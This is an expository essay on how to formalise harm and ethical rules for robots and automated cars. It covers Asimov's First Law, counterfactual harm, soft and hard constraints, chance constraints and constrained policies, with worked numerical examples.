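Dropping this phrase creates a loophole, as a story described by Clarke shows. Robots kept "rescuing" workers from short and fairly harmless exposures to gamma radiation, so officials obtained robots that could not injure people but had no duty to protect them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards somebody, knowing that it was fast enough to catch it, and then let it fall. Neither step breaks the shortened law. A controller that checks each input separately, but not the whole plan, has the same loophole.

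To avoid "allowing" harm, a robot must predict both that a person will come to harm if it carries on and that it could prevent the harm. Clarke observes that the probabilities in such predictions are mostly estimates, and that Asimov's stories are inconsistent about how to compare a likely minor harm to one person with an unlikely but serious harm to another. A robot that allows no harm would also have to stop people who knowingly take risks, because the word "allow" makes no exception for consent.

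### Robots that step in

Vanderelst and Winfield tried to put the inaction clause into a working robot. According to *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), they used two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Either of the arena's two goal positions could be dangerous. The "human" walked towards its goal and turned aside only if the other robot came within half a metre.

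The ethical robot ran what Vanderelst and Winfield call an ethical layer on top of its ordinary controller. The layer worked in a loop:

1. Generate possible movements: go to either goal, or intercept the "human" at one of three points on its path.
2. Predict the outcome of each, using the direction the "human" is facing and assuming that it walks in a straight line.
3. Score the outcomes and prohibit unacceptable movements. If none is left, generate more.

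Another module was meant to explain the robot's choices to people. When the "human" was predicted to move into danger, the robot abandoned its own goal and used its greater speed to block the way. In four experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield showed the robot following all three of Asimov's laws. The experiments support the design of the loop but avoid the hard parts of the First Law, because the "human" and the danger spots were already identified and the robot had very few things to predict.

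Alvarez and colleagues made the prediction harder. They simulated a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them lava, on which a robot and a "human" took turns to move one tile. The robot didn't know where the "human" was going. It used only the direction the "human" faced and the distance to the nearest lava. Each phrase of the law got a definition in code:

- To injure means to move onto a tile that a human occupies.
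- To allow harm means to let a human move onto a dangerous tile.
- Inaction means not attempting to stop the human.

The robot could save a "human" who was walking into the lava. Because somebody on a zigzag path can reach the lava without facing it beforehand, the robot used distance as well as direction, and treated anyone within six tiles of lava as being in danger. When Alvarez and colleagues moved the goal so that the path ran safely past the lava, the robot still tried to block the way. A shorter warning distance would make it interfere with fewer safe journeys, but also make it more likely to arrive too late. The First Law doesn't help to choose the distance, because it puts no value on freedom of movement. As Alvarez and colleagues point out, a robot could obey it by never letting its owner leave the house. Adding the Second Law wouldn't help, because the robot would treat an order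 to stand aside as a conflict with the First.

In a smaller grid with two people, the robot helped whoever was closer to the lava. If they were equally close, it saved whichever person its program happened to consider last, which depended only on the order of a list. The definition of inaction is also lenient, since any attempt to help counts as action. Alvarez and colleagues ask whether a robot that has tried and failed has obeyed the law, and how much effort is enough, but they leave both questions open.

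### Collisions as a substitute for harm

Gerdes and Thornton propose to avoid most of these problems by replacing harm with collision, on the grounds that a car is most likely to injure somebody by hitting them. They rewrite Asimov's laws as three ranked rules:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would break rule 1.
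3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object would break rule 1 or 2.

The car only has to sort objects into three categories and predict whether it will collide with them. Gerdes and Thornton considered this possible with the sensors of 2016, though with some classification errors. They proposed enforcing the ranking through the penalties for violating constraints.

The inaction clause disappears almost entirely. The car must not start a collision, but it has no duty to drive into an accident between other people to save one of them. Minor injuries, such as a hand caught in a door, remain the passenger's responsibility. Gerdes and Thornton mention in a footnote that a car could swerve to safety and leave two other vehicles unable to avoid each other. They hope that communication between vehicles and suitable constraints would prevent this.

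The rules also don't account for the severity of harm. Gerdes and Thornton concede that a minor injury to a pedestrian might cost society less than major property damage. They suggest that people might accept such results in return for cars that clearly put human life first, since collisions should be very rare.

The three rules give a result that is harder to accept in an example Goodall adapts from the psychologist Gary Marcus. A bus veers into the path of an automated car on a narrow bridge. The car can drive off the bridge and crash severely, or hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash. It can also try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash but might avoid a crash altogether. Under the rules, the car drives off the bridge, because that is the only option that doesn't risk hitting another vehicle.

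Goodall's own objective, in what he calls a primitive form, multiplies the severity s(x) of each possible outcome x by its probability and adds up the results:

f(X) = Σ s(x)·P(x | X), for each possible path X

Suppose a severe crash counts as 0.8 and a moderate one as 0.4, including injuries in both vehicles, and squeezing past has a 10 per cent chance of success. The scores are 0.8 for leaving the bridge, 0.4 for the head-on crash and 0.72 for squeezing past, so the car hits the bus. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and s the hardest part morally.

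### Impact speed and ethical emergency braking

The simplest measure of severity is the speed at which two bodies collide. An injury-risk curve is more refined and gives the probability of a given injury at each impact speed. The curve averages over many people, so without adjustment it understates the danger to an older driver.

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) used impact speed to train a controller for emergency braking. Three vehicles drive in a line, and the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The last vehicle also brakes fully, after a short communication delay. The controller chooses how the middle vehicle brakes. Full braking protects the middle vehicle from hitting the leader, but if it can brake harder and sooner than the vehicle behind, that vehicle runs into it.

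When two vehicles with masses m₁ (in front) and m₂ (behind) collide at a closing speed v, Wang and colleagues define the harm to each as

H₁ = v²·m₂/(m₁ + m₂) and H₂ = v²·m₁/(m₁ + m₂)

so the lighter vehicle suffers more. A 4.5-tonne vehicle that a 5.5-tonne vehicle hits from behind at 4 m/s suffers a harm of 8.8, and the heavier one suffers 7.2. The sum is 16, which is simply v². The masses always cancel in the total, so a controller that minimises total harm has no reason to protect the lighter vehicle more. (The masses still affect how the vehicles rebound, and so any second collision.) The number of people on board doesn't appear in the formula at all, and squaring the speed makes a hundred bumps at 1 m/s as bad as one crash at 10 m/s, although the bumps might hurt nobody.

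The controller learned by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network serves as the policy. Its reward penalised the squared closing speed in collisions, dangerously small gaps and jerky braking, and it included a bonus for stopping without a collision. Wang and colleagues then built a hybrid. It predicts the total harm under the learned policy and under the best constant deceleration, an earlier method, and uses whichever is lower. They tested four strategies in 10,000 simulated emergencies, with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s:

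| Strategy of the middle vehicle | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid, trained with soft actor-critic | 59.0% | 5.70 |
| Hybrid, trained with proximal policy optimisation | 59.7% | 5.62 |

The large improvement over full braking is plausible, because full braking ignores the vehicle behind. In one scenario the learned policy even accelerated briefly before it braked. But these results come from a simulation where the last vehicle behaved exactly as predicted, and the policy was evaluated with the same harm formula used to train it.

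A second test shows that counting collisions and measuring severity can lead to different choices. Wang and colleagues deliberately stopped training one network too early and ran it through 5,000 emergencies. It collided less often than constant deceleration did (74.7 per cent of emergencies against 85.3 per cent), but its average harm was higher (12.2 against 9.9).

### Harm as a comparison

Harm depends on what would otherwise have happened, so measuring severity accurately would still not be enough. Suppose a car steers into a fence and its driver breaks an arm. The manoeuvre saved the driver from something worse if the car would otherwise have hit a truck, but it injured the driver for nothing if the road was clear. The severity is the same in both cases.

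Philosophers call this view the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula and illustrated it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom die. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both save 80 per cent of patients, but they don't save the same people. Per 1,000 patients, the results are:

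| | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 500 | 400 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 100 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 300 | 400 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 200 | 100 |
| Total survivors | 800 | 800 |

Richens and colleagues compare each actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, here no treatment. With U for the patient's utility, the harm is

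h = average of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))

The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel a harm to another. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the risky one. The benefits, calculated the same way from gains, are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an objective that maximises expected survival scores the treatments equally.

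Their remedy is to subtract the harm again, with a weight λ:

V = U − λ·h

At λ = 1, the mild treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7. The risky treatment would match the mild one's score if it cured about 87 per cent of patients and killed the rest.

A trial alone is not enough to compute h, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. If a trial shows only that 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent with it, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 200 patients per thousand. The table assumes that the risky treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived without it and those who would have died. In general, Richens and colleagues need a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from chance. They can use it to rerun the same case with a different action while keeping the chance factors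 the same. Without such a model, they can only calculate an upper bound on the harm.

They also applied the method to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and at λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 2 per cent of the improvement cut the expected harm by 90 per cent. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, because the utility covers only symptoms. Including side effects would require separate terms in the utility.

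### A theorem about scoring outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that adjusting the objective, for instance by adding an extra penalty for deaths that follow the risky treatment, cannot in general replace a causal model. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome, as the costs and rewards described so far do. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem is that, for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that objective can produce strictly harmful actions, even if the controller retrains under the new conditions.

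The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each situation has a fixed default action, and harm means harm compared with it.
- The agent takes a single action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.
- There are at least two alternatives to the default, and the outcome matters to the user. For any two of the three actions, the best outcome of one must be better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated breaks this condition.

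The extra penalty fails if the treatments' effects change. At first it works, and the controller picks the mild treatment. Now suppose the two drugs swap effects. A manufacturing fault makes the mild drug kill 20 per cent of patients and cure the rest, while a new formula makes the risky drug cure 60 per cent and have no effect on the others. With either drug, 80 per cent of patients still survive, so the controller still picks the formerly mild drug, which now kills 100 patients per thousand who would have lived. Retraining does not help, because the survival rates are the same. An objective with the term λ·h would switch drugs, provided its causal model was up to date.

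The theorem guarantees that a damaging change exists but not that it is likely. Doctors who learned of the fault would revise the penalty, but they would then be doing the counterfactual reasoning for the controller.

A penalty on risk doesn't solve the problem either. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor, Alice, whose $80 investment will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her automated assistant can leave the investment alone, scale it up or down, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel it and give back the $80. Suppose the assistant maximises the average return minus 0.004 times the variance. Leaving the investment alone scores 60, adding the $10 scores 70 and cancelling scores 80. The assistant therefore cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average, because its objective penalises the market's fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them.

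### The choice of baseline

The main objection to counterfactual harm is that choosing the default action is itself a moral choice. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging negligence. Both are sensible, but they can give opposite answers. Suppose the risky treatment is already standard practice. It then does no harm, because it is compared with itself. Of every thousand patients given the mild treatment, 200 die, and the risky one would have saved 160 of them (if its effect doesn't depend on how a patient responds to the mild one). Changing the default therefore makes the mild treatment the harmful option, with a harm of 0.16. The default matters for cars too, since every automated car adds to a cyclist's risk compared with an empty road, but many may reduce it compared with an average human driver.

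Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to default actions for a related reason. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has taken the default action, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues think that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, if by accident. They use a default utility instead, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

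- The person's utility ends up below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The causal test has to handle cases where something else would have done the same damage. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. A plain comparison shows no harm, since the refugees would have died anyway. The causal test lets the analyst hold some actual facts fixed, in this case that the rebels killed nobody. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed the camp, so the bombing harmed them. The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses the same test, which becomes the ordinary "but for" test of causation when the analyst holds nothing fixed.

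In the main driving example from Beckers and colleagues, an automated car finds a stationary car ahead that it would hit in 8 seconds. Its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and Bob is hurt. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 if he were unhurt and 0 if he had hit the stationary car. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed him. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse for him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that the manoeuvre was justified. Bob replies that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If that option is included and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

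The verdict therefore depends on the list of options as well as on the default. Beckers and colleagues leave both open and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows exactly where people disagree. For example, not tipping a waiter is harm in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. That is a reasonable defence of a definition meant for courts and regulators, who can hear both sides after the event. But a controller needs both fixed beforehand, and a manufacturer that chooses them has an interest in leaving "alert the driver" off the list of options.

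Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models with few variables. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general but expect the models used in practice to be small. That may be true for a dispute over one accident, but it is less convincing for a car that chooses among a continuous range of steering angles several times a second. Richens and colleagues note that the rival definition can't handle their dosing example, where the dose also varies continuously.

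## Writing a principle as a constraint

A designer who has chosen a measure of harm can limit it with a constraint instead of adding it to the objective with a weight. The constraint "do not hit a pedestrian" then applies no matter how much the passengers would gain from violating it, as long as the car can satisfy it together with its other constraints.

### Duties as limits on the plan

Suppose a controller can pass a cyclist in three ways, leaving gaps of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5 m, and the closest pass is the quickest. If a constraint requires a gap of at least 1.5 m, the controller discards the closest pass however much time it saves, and uses the objective function to rank only the other two. Many deontologists describe duties in a similar way, as ruling out some acts and leaving people free to pursue their own goals through the rest.

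Gerdes and Thornton point out that this guarantee is strong. If every permitted path avoids pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, the car never has a collision that some combination of steering and braking could have prevented.

Physical limits and traffic rules have the same mathematical form when written as constraints, but only the traffic rules can be broken. The designer therefore has to decide which rules the controller may break, and when.

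### An infeasible braking problem

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 m to stop. A pedestrian steps onto the road 12 m ahead. A wall blocks the right side, and a constraint keeps the car out of the oncoming lane on the left. A second constraint forbids hitting the pedestrian.

Braking alone isn't enough, because after 12 m the car is still moving at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 12) = √33, or 5.7 m/s. Steering with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² would move the car about 2.6 m in the 0.8 seconds it takes to reach the pedestrian, which might be enough to miss them but would put the car in the oncoming lane. No available input satisfies both constraints, so the problem is infeasible.

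If no plan satisfies the constraints, an optimiser with no further instructions returns no plan, not even the least bad one. The objective function ranks only plans that satisfy the constraints, so hitting the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s and hitting them at 15 m/s are equally unacceptable. If the controller then repeated its last valid plan, made before the pedestrian appeared, it would not brake.

Gerdes and Thornton warn that every added constraint makes such conflicts more likely. They note that most conflicts are much milder than this one, such as having to cross a line to avoid a minor accident.

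### Slack variables and exact penalties

The usual remedy is a slack variable, an added quantity that lets the controller break a constraint at a stated penalty. A problem with one unknown shows how it works:

minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1

Without the constraint the best x is 2, and with it the best x is 1. The soft version adds a slack variable s and a linear penalty with weight ρ:

minimise (x − 2)² + ρ·s subject to x ≤ 1 + s and s ≥ 0

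The controller can now exceed 1, but each unit of excess adds a penalty of ρ. At x = 1, increasing x lowers (x − 2)² at a rate of 2 per unit, so the controller stays at 1 if ρ is 2 or more. If ρ is 1, it moves to x = 1.5, where the rate has fallen to 1 per unit. Some designers use a quadratic penalty, ρ·s², instead, which gives the solution x = (2 + ρ)/(1 + ρ).

| Penalty | Best x |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
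| Linear, weight 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear, weight 2 or more | 1 |
| Quadratic, weight 100 | 1.0099 |

Mathematicians call a penalty exact if it gives the solution of the original problem whenever that problem has one. A linear penalty with a large enough weight is exact. In this example, a quadratic penalty is not exact at any weight, because a tiny step past the limit adds almost no penalty and still brings a gain. Gerdes and Thornton describe a soft constraint as one that normally holds and carries a very high penalty only when the problem is infeasible. That description fits an exact penalty, but under a quadratic one the car always breaks its duty slightly, even when it could easily keep it.

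The threshold of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. The multiplier changes with the situation. If the passengers are in a greater hurry and the objective becomes (x − 5)², the multiplier rises to 8, and a linear penalty of 2 now gives x = 4, which breaks the limit. The designer needs a penalty larger than any multiplier the car will encounter, but not so large that the controller jerks the wheel.

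### Weighing returns in a dilemma

No plan in the braking problem satisfies both constraints, so exactness does not help. Let s₁ be the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian, in m/s, and s₂ the distance it strays over the centre line, in metres, with penalties of p₁ and p₂ per unit. Braking in a straight line incurs a penalty of 5.7·p₁. If the car has to cross the line by 1.5 m to get past, swerving incurs a penalty of 1.5·p₂. Ignoring comfort, the car swerves if p₂ is less than 3.8 times p₁.

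Making both penalties ten times larger changes nothing, since only their ratio matters. That ratio is the kind of exchange rate the designer wanted to avoid, and it applies in exactly the cases where people disagree most about what a car should do. A strict ranking of the constraints would avoid the ratio but has other difficulties. The ratio also has to depend on why the second constraint exists. Few people would object to a car crossing a painted line on an otherwise empty road to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but if a van is coming, the constraint protects the people inside it.

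Gerdes and Thornton accept this result. They call their scheme a hybrid, in which the car follows rules until it meets a dilemma and then resolves it by weighing the consequences. This still improves on a single cost function, because with exact penalties, comfort and punctuality can't outweigh a pedestrian's safety as long as a safe plan exists.

The shape of the penalty also has moral effects. Suppose a car that can no longer stop has to pass between two cyclists, and the gap is 0.4 m too narrow to give each the required 1.5 m of room. Linear penalties with equal weights give the same total whether one cyclist loses the whole 0.4 m or each loses 0.2 m. Quadratic penalties with a weight of 1 total 0.16 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so the controller splits the shortfall evenly. An engineer may choose the quadratic form because it is easier to solve, but that choice also sets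 a rule of fairness.

### A fixed response when no path is left

Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, does without penalties for broken duties. His model predictive controller minimises a weighted sum of deviation from a reference path, driving below the speed limit, and steering. The ethical rules are hard constraints, with a fixed response if they can't all hold:

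- The car stays on the road and never uses the sidewalk, even an empty one.
- It avoids every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian alike, ignoring characteristics such as age and gender.
- If no path satisfies these constraints, it brakes as hard as it can and keeps straight on, even if it hits somebody.

Németh derives the rules from Protestant ethics. He argues that designers who let a car break rules that bind human drivers are guilty of hubris, because neither the car nor its uncertain measurements can be held responsible. Braking in a straight line also makes the car predictable, which gives people a chance to get out of its way.

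In Németh's simulations, a child frightened by a dog has run into the road in front of a car while another vehicle is oncoming. Where there is room, the car steers left between the child and the oncoming vehicle, or passes on the right without touching the sidewalk. In the last scenario, an older pedestrian runs out to the child, and the car has no way around them. It brakes in a straight line and stops in time, though Németh notes that it might have hit them if they had been closer.

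The fixed response moves the weighing from the moment of danger to the design stage. If the wall in the braking problem were an empty sidewalk and a van filled the oncoming lane, Németh's car would hit the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s. A small measurement error can also make the car drive straight at somebody instead of steering around them, if the planner calculates that the gap is a centimetre too narrow. The main benefit Németh claims is that people can react to a predictable car. This remains untested, because his simulations leave out how pedestrians respond to the car and assume perfect detection.

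### Breaking as few rules as possible

A car that stops whenever its rules conflict can do harm by being in the way. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, cite news reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and, in March 2026, in Austin. When rules conflict, their method looks for the mildest way to break them.

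They write the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for how measured quantities should behave over time. A rule might be "always stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian" or "eventually reach the far side of the junction". Each rule has a robustness score, which is zero or more when the plan satisfies it. For the 2 m rule, the score is the smallest distance minus 2, so a plan that comes within 1.4 m scores −0.6. The controller then works in two stages:

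1. It keeps the non-negotiable rules strict and gives every negotiable rule a slack variable δ, so that the score must be at least −δ. It finds the smallest total slack, Δ_min, with which some plan is possible.
2. It considers plans with a total slack between Δ_min and Δ_min + α and estimates the risk that each poses to each road user. It discards a plan if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The plans that survive are called Pareto-optimal.

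From the plans that remain, the car takes the one closest to what its ordinary controller would have done.

One of the two simulated cases shows why the second stage is necessary. The car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. With the smallest possible slack, the car edges into the emergency lane, which breaks the rules as little as possible but leaves it in danger. With the second stage, it accelerates and steers further into the emergency lane, breaking the lane rule more to get clear sooner. In the other case, the car is in an alley with an ambulance behind it and no room to pull over, and a pedestrian starts to cross ahead. Under the chosen plan, the car bears gradually left while slowing smoothly.

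The method prevents freezing in both cases by allowing every rule to be broken except staying within the drivable area, and that includes the rule on distance from a pedestrian. The first stage adds up the slacks without weights, so a metre of lost clearance counts the same as a metre inside the emergency lane. In the experiments, the allowance α is 4. A distance of zero breaks a 2 m rule by only 2, so this allowance would cover hitting two people, and only the comparison of risks in the second stage would count against such a plan.

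Wu and Lyu avoid fixed weights by using a Pareto set, which leaves open who should bear the risk. But the car still has to pick one plan. Under their selection rule, the pedestrian gets the safer plan if it resembles normal driving. Resemblance to normal driving seems a weak reason for the most important choice in the procedure.

### The blocked lane

Ambulances and runaway vehicles are rare, whereas blocked lanes are part of daily driving. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a straight two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle in its lane. The car's objective is the sum of path error and steering from their first example. It can stop, pass on the left or pass on the right, and its choice depends on how the designer has written the lane boundaries:

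| Lane boundaries | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints, or very high penalties | The car stops and stays where it is |
| Low penalty on the centre line, as in a passing zone | It passes on the left if no traffic is coming |
| High penalty on the centre line, lower on the shoulder | It passes on the shoulder if that is safe |

Stopping may be the safest option for this car alone, but the passengers are stuck, and the car and the obstacle together form a larger obstacle for everybody behind. Gerdes and Thornton would keep the high penalty on crossing the centre line where the car can't see oncoming traffic in time, however long the delay. In every version, the car must avoid collisions.

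*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) applies the approach to model predictive control. According to Németh's summary, the design puts deontological rules in the constraints and utilitarian principles in the objective function. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) describes experiments in which a real vehicle drove along an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Thornton used virtue ethics to help set the relative weights of path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law.

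In New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, Thornton explains the options for a car that can get past an obstacle only by illegally crossing a line on the road. If the line is a strict constraint, the car stops. If the car crosses the line as little as possible, it passes so close to the obstacle that the passenger would be very uncomfortable. It can also swing wide, breaking the rule by more. A penalty on the distance over the line therefore makes the car pass closer to the obstacle. This matters little if the obstacle is a cardboard box, but if it is somebody changing a tyre, the pass that breaks the law least is also the most dangerous.

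### Is traffic law a cost or a constraint?

Gerdes and Thornton argue that traffic law works more like a cost than a constraint. American drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked vehicles. They balance the time saved against the likelihood and price of a ticket. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other cars to stop completely. If automated cars followed the rules rigidly, traffic would slow and the public might turn against them.

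Gerdes and Thornton suggest using constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for the rules of the road, which would let a car bend the law. They admit that a machine programmed to do this is unsettling. But they point out that Google had already let its cars exceed the speed limit where this was safer, and that a driver stuck behind a slow car in the fast lane will be no less annoyed if that car is driving itself.

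But how people treat the law when they drive doesn't settle how a manufacturer should treat it. A driver who speeds personally risks a fine, while a company that sets the penalty for speeding in a million cars is making a policy that no legislature has approved.

Gerdes later co-wrote *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which gives a different answer. It argues that treating the traffic code as one consideration to balance against others overlooks the rest of the law. American courts recognise a defence of necessity, so avoiding human harm can excuse speeding. A car may therefore leave its lane to avoid hitting a cyclist, but it may not break the law just because doing so is convenient. The paper puts three requirements in order: maintain the duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

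They find no such defence for exceeding an absolute speed limit because everyone else does. They also give a public policy reason for strict compliance. If automated cars obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing the code, which gives them more control over automated cars than over human drivers.

This seems the better answer for emergencies, and it keeps the decision with institutions that can defend it. It applies less clearly to the double-parked van, where nobody is in danger. That case depends largely on how the law is worded. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state codes, requires drivers to keep to their lane "as nearly as practicable". A reader's comment on the New Atlas article quotes an Australian rule that lets drivers cross the continuous lines around a painted traffic island to avoid an obstruction, if they can see approaching traffic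 and crossing is necessary, reasonable and safe. The constraint "never cross the line" mistranslates such a law. Adding the exception to the constraint would let the car pass the van without turning the law into a cost term.

A rule can also be too rigid when nothing is blocking the lane. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) opens with an automated car that follows a slow cyclist along a road with double yellow lines until the human driver takes control and passes the cyclist. The framework treats this intervention as evidence that the rule conflicts with human judgement. It expresses the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers as mathematical functions and uses them to score each possible trajectory. This brings the comparison of interests back into ordinary driving, so somebody again has to decide how much weight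 to give a policymaker's reasons relative to a passenger's.

### Constraints under uncertainty

The discussion so far has assumed exact information about where the pedestrian is and how well the brakes work. In reality the controller has only probabilities, so "do not hit anyone" has to be rewritten as a limit on the probability of a collision. The strictest limit is zero, which forbids driving altogether, as does a literal reading of Asimov's First Law.

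The common alternative in control engineering is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of breaking a limit:

P(collision) ≤ ε

With ε = 10⁻⁴ per trip, the car may make any trip on which the probability of a collision is at most one in ten thousand. Over 1,000 independent trips at that level, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent. Each trip satisfies the constraint, but few people would approve a single act with a 9.5 per cent chance of hitting someone.

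In their 2006 paper "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty", the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith use this kind of accumulation to argue against absolute duties. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolutist holds that nobody may kill an innocent person, even to save ten, but that shooting a deliberate attacker is permissible. The person with the gun can't be sure whether the skier is innocent or attacking deliberately. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, defending others is almost never permissible, so the absolutist needs a threshold for how likely innocence must be before shooting is forbidden.

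Suppose that shooting someone is permissible when the chance that they are innocent is at most 5 per cent (the figures here are illustrative). Two skiers each threaten a different group, and each is 4 per cent likely to be innocent. The theory permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent. Jackson and Smith conclude that absolutist theories cannot deal satisfactorily with uncertainty.

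Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that such duties protect people individually. Each skier has a claim not to be killed if innocent, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent and killed. No particular person faces the 7.8 per cent risk, so it violates nobody's claim, and shooting both skiers is as permissible as shooting either one alone.

The reply makes the duty consistent, but it changes the constraint that a controller needs. If the car passes a different pedestrian on each of its 1,000 trips, nobody faces a risk above 10⁻⁴. But a crossing guard whom it passes on every trip faces the full 9.5 per cent, and a limit on the risk per trip does not cap her total. To respect her claim, the controller would have to keep a record of the risk it had already imposed on her, and it is hard to express a duty that depends on the past in a reward for the present state.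 She also faces risk from all the other cars on the road, which no single controller can add up.

A "trip" is an arbitrary unit, and a limit ε on the probability of collision is meaningless until the designer says what period it covers. For example, a controller that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans in an hour. If each plan added an independent collision risk of 10⁻⁴, the chance of a collision within the hour would be about 97 per cent. In practice, successive plans overlap, so their risks don't simply accumulate like this.

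### Constraints on a whole policy

One way to cover a longer period is to constrain the policy instead of each separate action. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, do this for a Markov decision process. They object to putting ethics into the reward, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour and because a single number blends things that have no common unit. Their system solves

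maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here V(π) is the expected discounted reward that the policy π earns on its task, and ρ is a moral principle that is either true or false of a policy. A policy can be described by μ(s, a), the discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. V(π) is a weighted sum of these numbers. If ρ is a linear condition on them, standard linear programming finds the best policy that satisfies ρ.

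Svegliato and colleagues give three such principles, which they present as simplified versions of ethical theories:

- Divine command theory: the policy has zero probability of entering any state on a forbidden list.
- Prima facie duties, a theory in which duties can conflict: neglecting a duty in a given state carries a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- Virtue ethics: in every state, the policy does something that a moral exemplar did in that state.

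They tested the principles on a simulated car crossing a city. On each road the car can drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it, and pedestrian traffic is heavy with a probability of 0.2. Without a moral principle, it takes the shortest route and always speeds. Svegliato and colleagues call the loss of task value compared with this car the price of morality:

| Constraint | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
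|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplar who drives cautiously | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Exemplar who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

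The reward measures travel time and the comparison is with a car that speeds everywhere, so the first row is the time lost by obeying the speed limit. The cautious exemplar loses exactly as much time as the longer list of forbidden states, because both lead the car to drive at the limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Two theories that philosophers regard as rivals can produce the same driving if the designer gives them the same content.

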